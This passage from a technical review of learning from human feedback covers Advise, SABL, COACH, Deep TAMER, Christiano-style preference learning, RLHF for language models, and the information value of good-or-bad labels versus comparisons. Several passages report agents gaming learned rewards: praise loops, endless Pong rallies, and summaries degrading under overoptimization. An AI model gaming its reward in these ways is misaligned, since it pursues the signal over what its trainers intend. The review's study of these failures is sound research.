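The formula judges each action separately. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer had one best action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counted against the others. Each action $a$ then gets a probability proportional to

$$C^{D_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} D_j}.$$

Advise combines the labels with what the agent has learned from the game by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the agent's experience gives left 60% and right 40%, and the labels give left 20% and right 80%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the agent goes right 73% of the time.

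Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program in place of the trainer. They compared it with three methods that first turned labels into points. They used a scale where 0 is the total score of the agent learning alone and 1 is the maximum possible. When every action got a correct label, Advise scored 0.45 in Frogger and the best of the other methods scored 0.16. When the program labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored 0.22 in Frogger and the best of the others scored 0.09, but in Pac-Man Advise scored 0.13 and one of the others scored 0.25.

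One of the comparison methods added the labels to the game's reward, and its agents sometimes got stuck in loops when labels were rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near. The labelling program did not favour praise overall, so adding labels to a reward can evidently cause loops even without a bias towards praise.

Advise also needs an estimate of $C$. When the true accuracy was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, while an estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games. But Griffith and colleagues warned that an overestimate can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are rare. With an estimate of 1, a single mistaken bad label can rule out an action.

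Griffith and colleagues claimed to avoid converting labels into values. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels still does this. The objection is fair about the wording, since $D$ is a number, but a larger $D$ only makes the agent more certain about an action. It doesn't add to a total that the agent tries to increase, so the agent has no reason to go back for more praise.

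Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The agent treated each label as having a 70% chance of being right. Over 1,000 games of learning on two boards, it averaged 462 and 413 points with the volunteers' labels, 444 and 372 with a simulated trainer's, and 426 and 354 with none.

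Cederborg and colleagues had expected the people to do worse than the program. They suggested that the program recognized only one way of winning and marked other winning moves as bad, while people approved of several ways to win. The experiment therefore shows that people's labels were useful, but the program it compares them with was often wrong. It is also evidence against the assumption that a trainer has only one best action in mind.

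### What an unmarked action can mean

Cederborg's volunteers gave no label to about 30% of the actions they saw, and TAMER and Advise learn nothing from those actions. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argued in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) that ignoring unlabeled actions often throws away information, because people differ in what they leave unlabeled. For example, one trainer may withhold a reward to show that the agent has failed, while another may withhold punishment to show that it is doing well (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, 2015).

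Loftin and colleagues treated feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. Their method, known as SABL, includes rates for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. Let $\mu_+$ be the share of right actions that the trainer leaves unmarked, and $\mu_-$ the share of wrong ones. If the trainer makes no mistakes, and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, then

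$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\mu_+}{\mu_+ + \mu_-}.$$

A trainer who praises freely but seldom punishes might leave 10% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones unmarked. When this trainer is silent, the probability that the action is right is 0.11. For a trainer with the opposite habits, it is 0.89. If a trainer leaves right and wrong actions unmarked at the same rate, silence carries no information, so TAMER can skip the update without losing any.

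The agent usually doesn't know these rates, but it can estimate them while it learns. Suppose it tries four actions equally often in the same situation, and only one is right. If the trainer praises one action and never punishes, the agent can infer that this trainer responds only to right actions, so silence suggests the other three are wrong. If the trainer punishes three and says nothing about the fourth, the fourth is probably right. An extended version of the method alternates between estimating the trainer's strategy from its current guess about the right behaviour and revising that guess.

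Loftin and colleagues found in user studies that people did use a variety of strategies. With human trainers, both versions of the method learned a contextual bandit task, in which no choice affects later ones, faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. For tasks with a sequence of decisions, the supporting evidence came from simulated trainers. The inference also requires the trainer to keep to one strategy, a condition stated in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), which reports a related set of user studies.

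Cederborg and colleagues tried a simpler approach and interpreted every silence the same way. The agent learned better when silence counted as good, even when people had been told that it would count as bad. People may tend to be silent when they are satisfied, but treating silence as approval would have helped in this experiment even if silence had meant nothing. The recorded moves were better than random ones, so the agent did better when it counted every action in the videos as good than when it counted every one as bad.

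Telling people what silence would mean did not improve their labels. When the instructions said the agent would take silence as approval, the agent's scores fell to 447 and 371. When the instructions said silence would count against an action, the scores were 459 and 410, close to the original results. Asking people to follow a particular convention may therefore produce worse data than letting them label as they like.

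### Labels that depend on what the agent was doing before

A trainer may praise a dog for sitting until it sits reliably, and then stop. SABL's fixed rates don't account for this change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues argued that the trainer's choice between good and bad feedback also changes, because people judge an action partly by how the agent has been behaving.

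They tested this with a virtual dog that had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. People recruited online learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw how such a dog behaved. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants gave feedback with a slider that ran from $-50$ (a mild electric shock) to $+50$ (praise and treats).

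The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round it always took the detour, whatever it had done before, so every group judged the same first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people praised the step if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. If they had had two keys instead of a slider, the usual label for the same step would have changed from good to bad. This would be a contradiction or a mistake for TAMER, SABL and Advise, because all three assume that the trainer's opinion of an action does not depend on the agent's current policy.

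MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of these values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. The advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is positive when an action is better than what the agent would do on average.

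Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 1, the detour 5 and the shortest permitted route 10. An agent that chooses the green route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time has an average of 1.65. Later it chooses the best route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, and the average is 9.3:

| Route | Value | Advantage early on | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|
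| Through the green squares | 1 | −0.65 | −8.3 |
| Detour | 5 | +3.35 | −4.3 |
| Shortest permitted route | 10 | +8.35 | +0.7 |

A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would praise the detour at first and punish it later. Praise for the best route would shrink as the agent learned to take it, which would fit the decline in rewards that Isbell and colleagues saw with Cobot.

But the dog experiment only partly fits the advantage function. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, because its action is no better or worse than its policy's average. Participants still punished it at least as harshly as they punished the good dog for getting worse. They may have been comparing the step with the route they wanted, or losing patience with a dog that did not improve. The results show that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but not that people compare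 each action with the agent's average.

*Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* (COACH), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, changes the policy directly. After action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ receives feedback $f$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\, \pi_{\theta}(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_{\theta}(s_t, a_t)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\pi_{\theta}$ is the direction in which the action's probability rises fastest. Good feedback makes the action more likely, bad feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The division by $\pi_{\theta}$ corrects for the fact that common actions receive feedback more often.

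If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The same holds if the trainer adds an equal amount for every action in a state, for example by being generous with praise. The probabilities of the actions always add up to one, so they can't all become more likely, and the extra praise cancels out on average. However, the mathematics doesn't show whether real feedback meets the condition. KTO, the later method for language models, also compares each response with a standard that changes as the model learns.

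MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds based on its camera images. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send $+1$, $-1$ or $+4$. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to actions before that. The weight halved about every half second for $+1$ and $-1$ but took nearly four minutes to halve for $+4$, so the trainer could use $+4$ to reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

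With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up in stages. For one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally pressed $+4$.

MacGlashan and colleagues also built a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn the praised action. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still in front of the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then praised it once, and it drove forward. TAMER corrects its prediction towards the latest feedback. A single press was less than the earlier bursts had led it to predict, so its prediction for staying still fell below the one for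 moving. In COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the action.

This problem depends on the strength of the feedback. A trainer who always pressed once would not cause it, since a prediction that starts at zero would approach $+1$ from below. The robot study is also weak evidence about ordinary users, because one of the paper's co-authors did all the training and used techniques that COACH supports and TAMER does not.

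### Deep TAMER

All these agents needed hand-designed features, such as the number of holes in a Tetris stack or the amount of pink in part of the robot's camera image. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network that took the screen image as input, and called the method *Deep TAMER*. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls.

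Two successive screen images contain 51,200 numbers, too many for a network to learn to interpret from 15 minutes of feedback. Before involving a trainer, Warnell and colleagues therefore trained an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, on screens from random play. Its first half reduced the two images to 100 numbers. During training with a person, the agent only had to learn a small network to predict the trainer's feedback for each of the game's four actions from these 100 numbers. As in TAMER, the agent took the action with the highest predicted feedback.

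For each piece of feedback $h$ and each recent action, the network minimises

$$w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2,$$

where $w$ is the probability that the trainer meant that action. Original TAMER instead adds up its predictions for the recent actions, weighted by credit, and compares the sum with $h$. Deep TAMER treats $h$ as a separate label on each of them.

Warnell and colleagues gave equal weight to delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Four seconds is much longer than a human reaction time, but trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell. In a small comparison, agents did worse with one of the gamma distributions that Knox and Stone had suggested, which gave too little credit to the throw. The right assumption about delay depends on when the result of an action becomes visible.

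The agent also stored every piece of feedback with the actions it might refer to. It learned from new feedback immediately, and every ten steps it learned again from a random sample of the stored feedback. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so this *replay* let the network keep learning between key presses and learn from each press several times.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. Six of the agents beat their trainer's average score, and the other three matched it. On average, the agents passed their trainers after seven minutes, and by the end they had also passed a professional game tester's score from earlier research. Nine people who used the original TAMER on the same images failed to train a useful agent. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms also learned nothing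 useful in 15 minutes. Published scores for such methods after days of training ranged from 35 to 70 points out of 270.

People can therefore use good-or-bad feedback to teach a skill they don't have, at least when they can easily see whether an attempt succeeded. Bowling suits the method unusually well because anyone can count fallen pins, and because a program that learns only from the score gets little guidance about each movement. The trainers' own scores were also a modest target, because they came from people's first two games. The 15 minutes don't include the time spent training the autoencoder, and Warnell and colleagues tested no other game.

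Deep TAMER kept the assumption that the trainer's opinion of an action stays the same. If trainers become stricter, as MacGlashan and colleagues' results suggest they might, replay could make the problem worse, because the network keeps learning from praise that the trainer would no longer give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks as Deep COACH and compared it with Deep TAMER and the original COACH in Minecraft. The agents learned only from the screen image and human feedback.

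## 2017 to 2022: why language-model training adopted pairwise comparisons

TAMER, COACH and Deep TAMER all learned while a person watched. Deep TAMER's sessions lasted 15 minutes, but the standard programs that learned Atari games from the score practised for hundreds or thousands of hours, too long for anyone to give feedback throughout. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore collected people's pairwise comparisons of less than 1% of an agent's play, trained a reward model on them, and let the agent practise with the model supplying the reward. Researchers at OpenAI later used the same procedure for language models.

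### Comparing short clips

The system ran three processes at once. As the agent played, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. A rater watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its play and chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell". The reward model learned from these answers.

The model predicted a reward $\hat{r}$ for every step of a clip $c$, and the clip's reward was the sum:

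$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{e^{R(c_1)}}{e^{R(c_1)} + e^{R(c_2)}}, \qquad R(c) = \sum_{t \in c} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to clips. It also handles credit assignment without TAMER's assumption about reaction times. If raters keep choosing clips in which a robot lands on its feet, the model can fit their choices by assigning the landing a high reward. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%.

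Raters needed three to five seconds per pair. On eight tasks with simulated robots, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one that received the true reward. The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm trained on the score, because raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car. With 900 comparisons, given in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task whose reward function is hard to write. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

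### Reasons for comparing instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues gave consistency as their main reason for using comparisons. They found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* later gave a similar explanation, that people find it hard to demonstrate many tasks or give evaluative feedback on them, and that comparing is more natural.

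They also ran an experiment that replaced comparisons with scores. A program gave the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers thought this was probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made them hard to predict. In the Atari games, they had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. The two methods often gave different results in these games, but neither was consistently better.

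The Atari version is the closest the paper comes to a test of good-or-bad labels, and comparisons had no general advantage in it. However, a program supplied both kinds of label without error, so the experiment doesn't test the main reason for using comparisons, which was that people are inconsistent when they give scores.

Comparisons may also have helped to keep agents from moving in loops, though Christiano and colleagues did not claim this benefit. Their agents looked far ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.995, and Knox and Stone had found that agents trained on praise at such values tend to loop. A rater who compares two clips cannot favour both, so a general tendency to praise does not enter the data. Christiano and colleagues also shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and removed early endings of episodes, such as when a robot falls. An agent could then no longer gain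 by putting off the end of the task, though the researchers removed the endings because an ending gives the agent information about the task.

### From clips to summaries and answers

Three papers from OpenAI applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on summarising Reddit posts and used larger models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on many kinds of requests, most of them from users of OpenAI's models.

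| Paper | What the rater saw | Labels for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two clips | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Four continuations or summaries, to pick the best | 5,000 for a style, up to 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine answers, to rank | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

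Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score each text from 1 to 10. They acknowledged that a score can carry more information than a choice, but they stopped using scores because people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently. Scores also made the raters' work hard to check, since two good raters often agreed on the order of the texts but used the scale differently. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the checks with a simple strategy, such as always answering 7. The scores also tended to drift during training as raters adjusted to the model's changing output. MacGlashan and colleagues had seen much the same with the virtual dog, where people's feedback on a step depended on the dog's earlier behavior.

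Suppose one rater scores three summaries 5, 6 and 8, and another scores the same three 7, 8 and 9. An 8 is the first rater's highest score and the second rater's middle one, but both rank the summaries in the same order, so their comparisons would be identical. If the raters could only press "good" or "bad", and both pressed "good" for anything they would score 7 or higher, the first would mark one summary good and the second would mark all three good.

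Good-or-bad labels would therefore have kept some of the problems with scores. Raters would still have had different standards, and a rater whose standards rose during training would have started labeling text bad that they had earlier labeled good. But raters would not have had to make fine distinctions, which was another complaint about scores. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ziegler and colleagues report trying good-or-bad labels from people. How much a model can learn from each kind of label is a separate, statistical question.

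Comparisons were not especially consistent either. When two of the researchers on Ziegler's team each picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Comparing texts also did not ensure that raters judged the right thing. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly looking for copied text, which is a quick way to check accuracy.

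Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters more closely and cited research on evaluating chatbots to support using comparisons rather than ratings. To check for drift, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one unchanged model in most batches of work. Each side's share of wins stayed roughly constant, which suggests that comparisons drift less than scores, although the closer supervision may also have helped.

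Ouyang and colleagues followed the method of the two earlier papers and asked for rankings to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These pairs overlap, so a model learns less from them than from the same number of separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

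By 2022, OpenAI's raters were also giving each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and marking yes or no for specific faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used these scores and yes-or-no marks to evaluate the finished models, but trained the reward model only on the rankings.

### TAMER's assumptions applied to text

Christiano and colleagues noted that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. COACH learns only while the trainer is giving feedback, which they thought infeasible for agents that need thousands of hours of experience. Both remarks are about games and robots, so explaining why nobody trained language models in TAMER's way requires comparing its assumptions with the numbers in the later papers.

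Having a trainer present while the agent learns does not work for language models because they write too much text. Ziegler and colleagues' models wrote 2 million samples during reinforcement learning, about 33 for every human label in the largest runs. At ten seconds per sample, a person would need more than 5,500 hours to read them.

A TAMER trainer can correct the reward model's mistakes as soon as the agent acts on them. Nobody corrects a fixed reward model, so it can replace the trainer only for a limited time. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries more and more strongly against a fixed reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the tennis game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The agent sometimes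 learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep people involved throughout training by collecting new labels while the model trained. This made the software complicated, and by the time they identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that rater's answers. They recommended instead working in batches, as Stiennon and colleagues did, by training the reward model, training the language model against it, and then collecting new labels on the new model's text. With batches, people give feedback only between rounds of training, which is enough to correct the reward model but leaves long periods with nobody watching. One night, a programming error made Ziegler's model seek the text that raters would like least. The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned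 to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They later suggested giving raters a way to stop a run.

**Feedback within seconds, on a single step.** In the token-by-token view, a step is one piece of a word, and a trainer can't judge it alone. "Lemon" could begin either a helpful answer about the sliced apple or a useless one. In Mountain Car, TAMER used the timing of feedback to work out which action the trainer meant. This doesn't work for summaries, because a rater reads an article of up to 500 tokens and then the summary before pressing a key, so the timing doesn't show which word was at fault.

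Christiano and colleagues had already found that judging single moments was inefficient. Raters took a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, and single frames would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. In text, the practical unit is the whole response. The computer records which response each label belongs to, so the rater can take as long as necessary, but one judgement covers every word. Christiano's reward model could learn which steps of a clip mattered, whereas the reward models for text gave a single number for the complete response.

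TAMER scores every available action and picks the highest-scoring one, which is practical only if there are few enough actions to score. If each token is an action, a computer can score all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but the scores would have to predict how people judge unfinished sentences. If the action is a whole response, there are far too many to score. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were 24 tokens long, and there are about $10^{113}$ sequences of that length.

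TAMER's rule still works on a sample of the possible actions. Stiennon and colleagues had a model write up to 512 summaries of a post, scored them with the reward model and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-N*. This requires no further training of the language model, but the model has to write hundreds of summaries to deliver one. Reinforcement learning moves the extra computation into training, so the finished model can write a single response.

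Knox and Stone did not report how many labels their Tetris agents received. But the agents placed less than one piece per second, so a 15-minute session contained fewer than 900 placements to judge. The agents could learn from so few labels because Knox and Stone had described the board with 22 hand-designed features.

A pretrained language model already represents much about text, which partly replaces such features. For the two writing styles, Ziegler and colleagues got similar results with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels, and worse results with fewer than 5,000. Summarization needed more labels. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models by about 1.1 percentage points, with no sign that 64,000 was enough. So a few hundred labels would probably have been too few even for the two styles, but the number needed depends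 heavily on the task.

### What carried over from TAMER

TAMER's central idea remained in use through all these changes. Knox and Stone had argued that predicting a trainer's feedback is a supervised learning problem, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The reward models of 2017 to 2022 were also trained by supervised learning, with comparisons as the labels.

Language-model training also kept the one-step decision problem, which suits text better than it suited robots. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit environment, with one reward for the whole response. A discount factor of zero therefore ignores no later rewards, and the model can't collect more reward by repeating a cycle of actions.

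This holds only if the whole response counts as one action. If each token is an action, the reward arrives after the last one, and a discount factor of zero gives the earlier tokens no credit. Even with a factor of 0.9, the first token of a 48-token summary gets credit for only 0.7% of the reward. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. used an algorithm that worked token by token, so they set the discount factor to 1.

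Because OpenAI used a reward model and treated the task as a one-step problem, it could also have trained on good-or-bad labels. Raters could have marked whole responses in batches, and the reward model could have learned to predict the marks, as an ordinary classifier does. Researchers in translation and dialogue did train systems on ratings in these years. Live training by a watching person was ruled out because the assumptions behind it fail for text, but those failures don't favour comparisons over good-or-bad labels. If anything, the need for tens of thousands of labels favours good-or-bad labels, which are cheaper. Researchers at the time said they preferred comparisons because raters made them more consistently, a view based on experience with numerical scores.

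## How much a good-or-bad label tells a learner, compared with a pairwise comparison

OpenAI's researchers valued comparisons for their consistency, but labels can be consistent without being useful. If a rater marks every answer good, the labels are perfectly consistent and a model learns nothing from them. A label helps only to the extent that it depends on the quality of the answer, and calculating that extent requires a formula for how raters decide.

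### The rating threshold

For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model supplies the formula. The natural counterpart for binary labels gives the rater a *rating threshold* $t$, the reward at which good and bad are equally likely:

$$P(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - t\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparing the answer with an imagined one whose reward is $t$, so the rater marks an answer good 73% of the time if its reward is 1 above the threshold.

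The threshold depends on the rater and the prompt. A strict rater has a higher threshold than a lenient one, and the same rater may expect less of an answer to a hard legal question than of advice about sliced apples.

### Bits and Fisher information

A binary label and a comparison each have two outcomes, so neither can carry more than one bit of information. They reach that limit only if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. If a rater marks 95% of all answers good, a label from that rater carries at most

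$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

A lenient rater doesn't lower the limit on how much a learner can learn from a comparison. If the two answers appear in random order, the first and the second are equally likely to win, however lenient the rater is.

These are only upper limits because some of the variation in labels is noise. A rater who flips a coin produces a full bit per label but no information about quality. *Fisher information* is a better measure because it reflects how precisely the data determine an unknown number. With $n$ independent observations that each carry information $I$, the best estimate is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. For a yes-or-no outcome that follows the logistic formula with probability $p$, the information is $p(1-p)$.

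Suppose answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, and the learner has to estimate the difference. A rater who compares them picks A with probability 0.731, so one comparison carries $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$. With binary labels, the learner estimates each reward separately and subtracts, so the uncertainties add up:

$$I_{\text{labels}} = \left(\frac{1}{p_A(1-p_A)} + \frac{1}{p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^{-1}$$

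Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the rater marks A and B good. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | A marked good | B marked good | Information in two labels | Pairs of labels equal to one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 0.110 | 1.8 |
| −3 (lenient) | 98% | 95% | 0.013 | 15 |
| 3 (strict) | 12% | 5% | 0.032 | 6 |

To estimate the difference to within about 0.1, a learner would need roughly 510 comparisons, 910 pairs of labels from the rater with a threshold of 0, or 7,900 pairs from the lenient rater. These figures come from the two formulas, not from an experiment, under the assumptions that the learner knows the threshold and that both kinds of judgement are equally noisy.

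Labels from a lenient rater are worth so little because they are nearly always the same. Suppose one rater marks both answers and gives one good and one bad. The probability that A is the good one is then

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_A(1-p_B) + (1-p_A)\,p_B} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The threshold has dropped out, so two opposite labels are worth exactly one comparison. Two matching labels add almost nothing about the difference. With a threshold of 0, the labels are opposite half the time, but with a threshold of −3 they are opposite only 6% of the time, so it takes about 16 pairs to get one that works like a comparison.

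Comparisons lose their advantage when the answers are far apart. If A's reward is 4 higher than B's, A wins 98% of the time, so one more win adds little information about the size of the gap. A comparison then provides 0.018 units of information about the gap, while two labels with the threshold halfway between the answers provide 0.052. With that threshold, the two methods are equally informative at a gap of about 2.1, where the better answer wins 89% of the time. Comparisons are therefore best for choosing between two similar answers, and labels for separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

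A rater reads two answers to make one comparison or to give two labels, so the ratios in the table also hold per answer read. To match one comparison, a developer needs 3.6 single labels at a threshold of 0, or 31 at a threshold of −3. Labels are therefore the better buy if each costs less than 28% of the price of a comparison at the first threshold, or less than 3% at the second. At the more lenient threshold of −3, a paid rater's label is unlikely to be that cheap, because the rater has to read every answer, but a user's thumbs-up may be.

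These results depend heavily on the assumption of equal noise, which only experiments can test. If the noise comes from the rater's impression of each answer, a comparison contains the noise of two impressions, and the spread of its noise is about 1.4 times as large. Its information then falls to 0.111, practically the same as that of two labels with the threshold at 0, but still almost nine times that of two labels from the lenient rater. If people instead judge more accurately when they see two answers side by side, a comparison gives more information than the table indicates.

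### What comparisons cancel and what they leave out

The table also assumes a known threshold. In practice, labels come from many people with different thresholds. Suppose a strict rater with a threshold of 2 sees only answer A, and a lenient rater with a threshold of −2 sees only answer B. The strict rater marks A good 27% of the time, and the lenient rater marks B good 88% of the time, so the worse answer looks far better. If either rater had compared the two answers, A would have won 73% of the time.

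Comparisons cancel out the difficulty of the prompt in the same way. When nearly every answer to a hard question gets a thumbs-down, the labels may show only that the question was hard, whereas comparing two answers to that question shows which one handled it better.

Developers can partly correct for leniency if each rater labels many answers. Someone who marks 95% of a random sample good evidently has a low threshold, and the learner can adjust for that. This doesn't work for a user who clicks only once. The users who click also may not be typical of all users.

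Pairwise comparisons don't show whether either answer is useful. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that they also can't determine items' qualities unless a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. In language-model training, raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparisons link answers to different prompts. Binary labels can therefore show something that these comparisons alone can't, such as that a model writes good recipes but bad computer programs, at least if people apply similar standards to both.

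### Do people compare more accurately than they score?

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argued in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that asking people for comparisons can be better than asking for scores, because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. If they did, scores would always be at least as informative as comparisons. Anyone can turn scores into a ranking by sorting them, and under the *data processing inequality*, a rule in information theory, processing data cannot add information.

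They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
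|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

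The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing was faster and had a lower rate of error or disagreement in every task, though some of the time saved may come from people giving one answer per pair instead of one per item. Disagreement was only 5 and 2 percentage points lower on the two matters of opinion, which are the tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers.

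A less noisy judgement can still be worth less if it contains less detail. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how much lower the noise in comparisons has to be. They assumed that a score is an item's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For comparisons they used the *Thurstone model*, which resembles Bradley-Terry but has normal noise, here with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. With $d$ items and a large number $n$ of judgements spread evenly over them, the smallest achievable average squared error, in the worst case, is

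$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

The number $\kappa$ is at most one quarter, and it shrinks when the items' qualities can differ widely relative to the noise, because the results of some comparisons are then almost certain. Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so whether to compare or to score depends on the noise in each kind of judgement, and collecting more of both doesn't change which is better.

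The formulas give little practical guidance about where the dividing line is, because almost any real task falls between the two bounds. Comparisons are certain to do better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy, according to the upper bound. Scores are certain to do better only if they are less than about one seventieth as noisy as comparisons, according to the lower bound. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose when the noise is low, and recommend first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

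They then estimated whole lists of values from the judgements of five people at a time. For distances between cities, where comparing had been much more accurate, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 and 0.508. For spelling mistakes, the two methods were practically equal, at 0.358 and 0.350.

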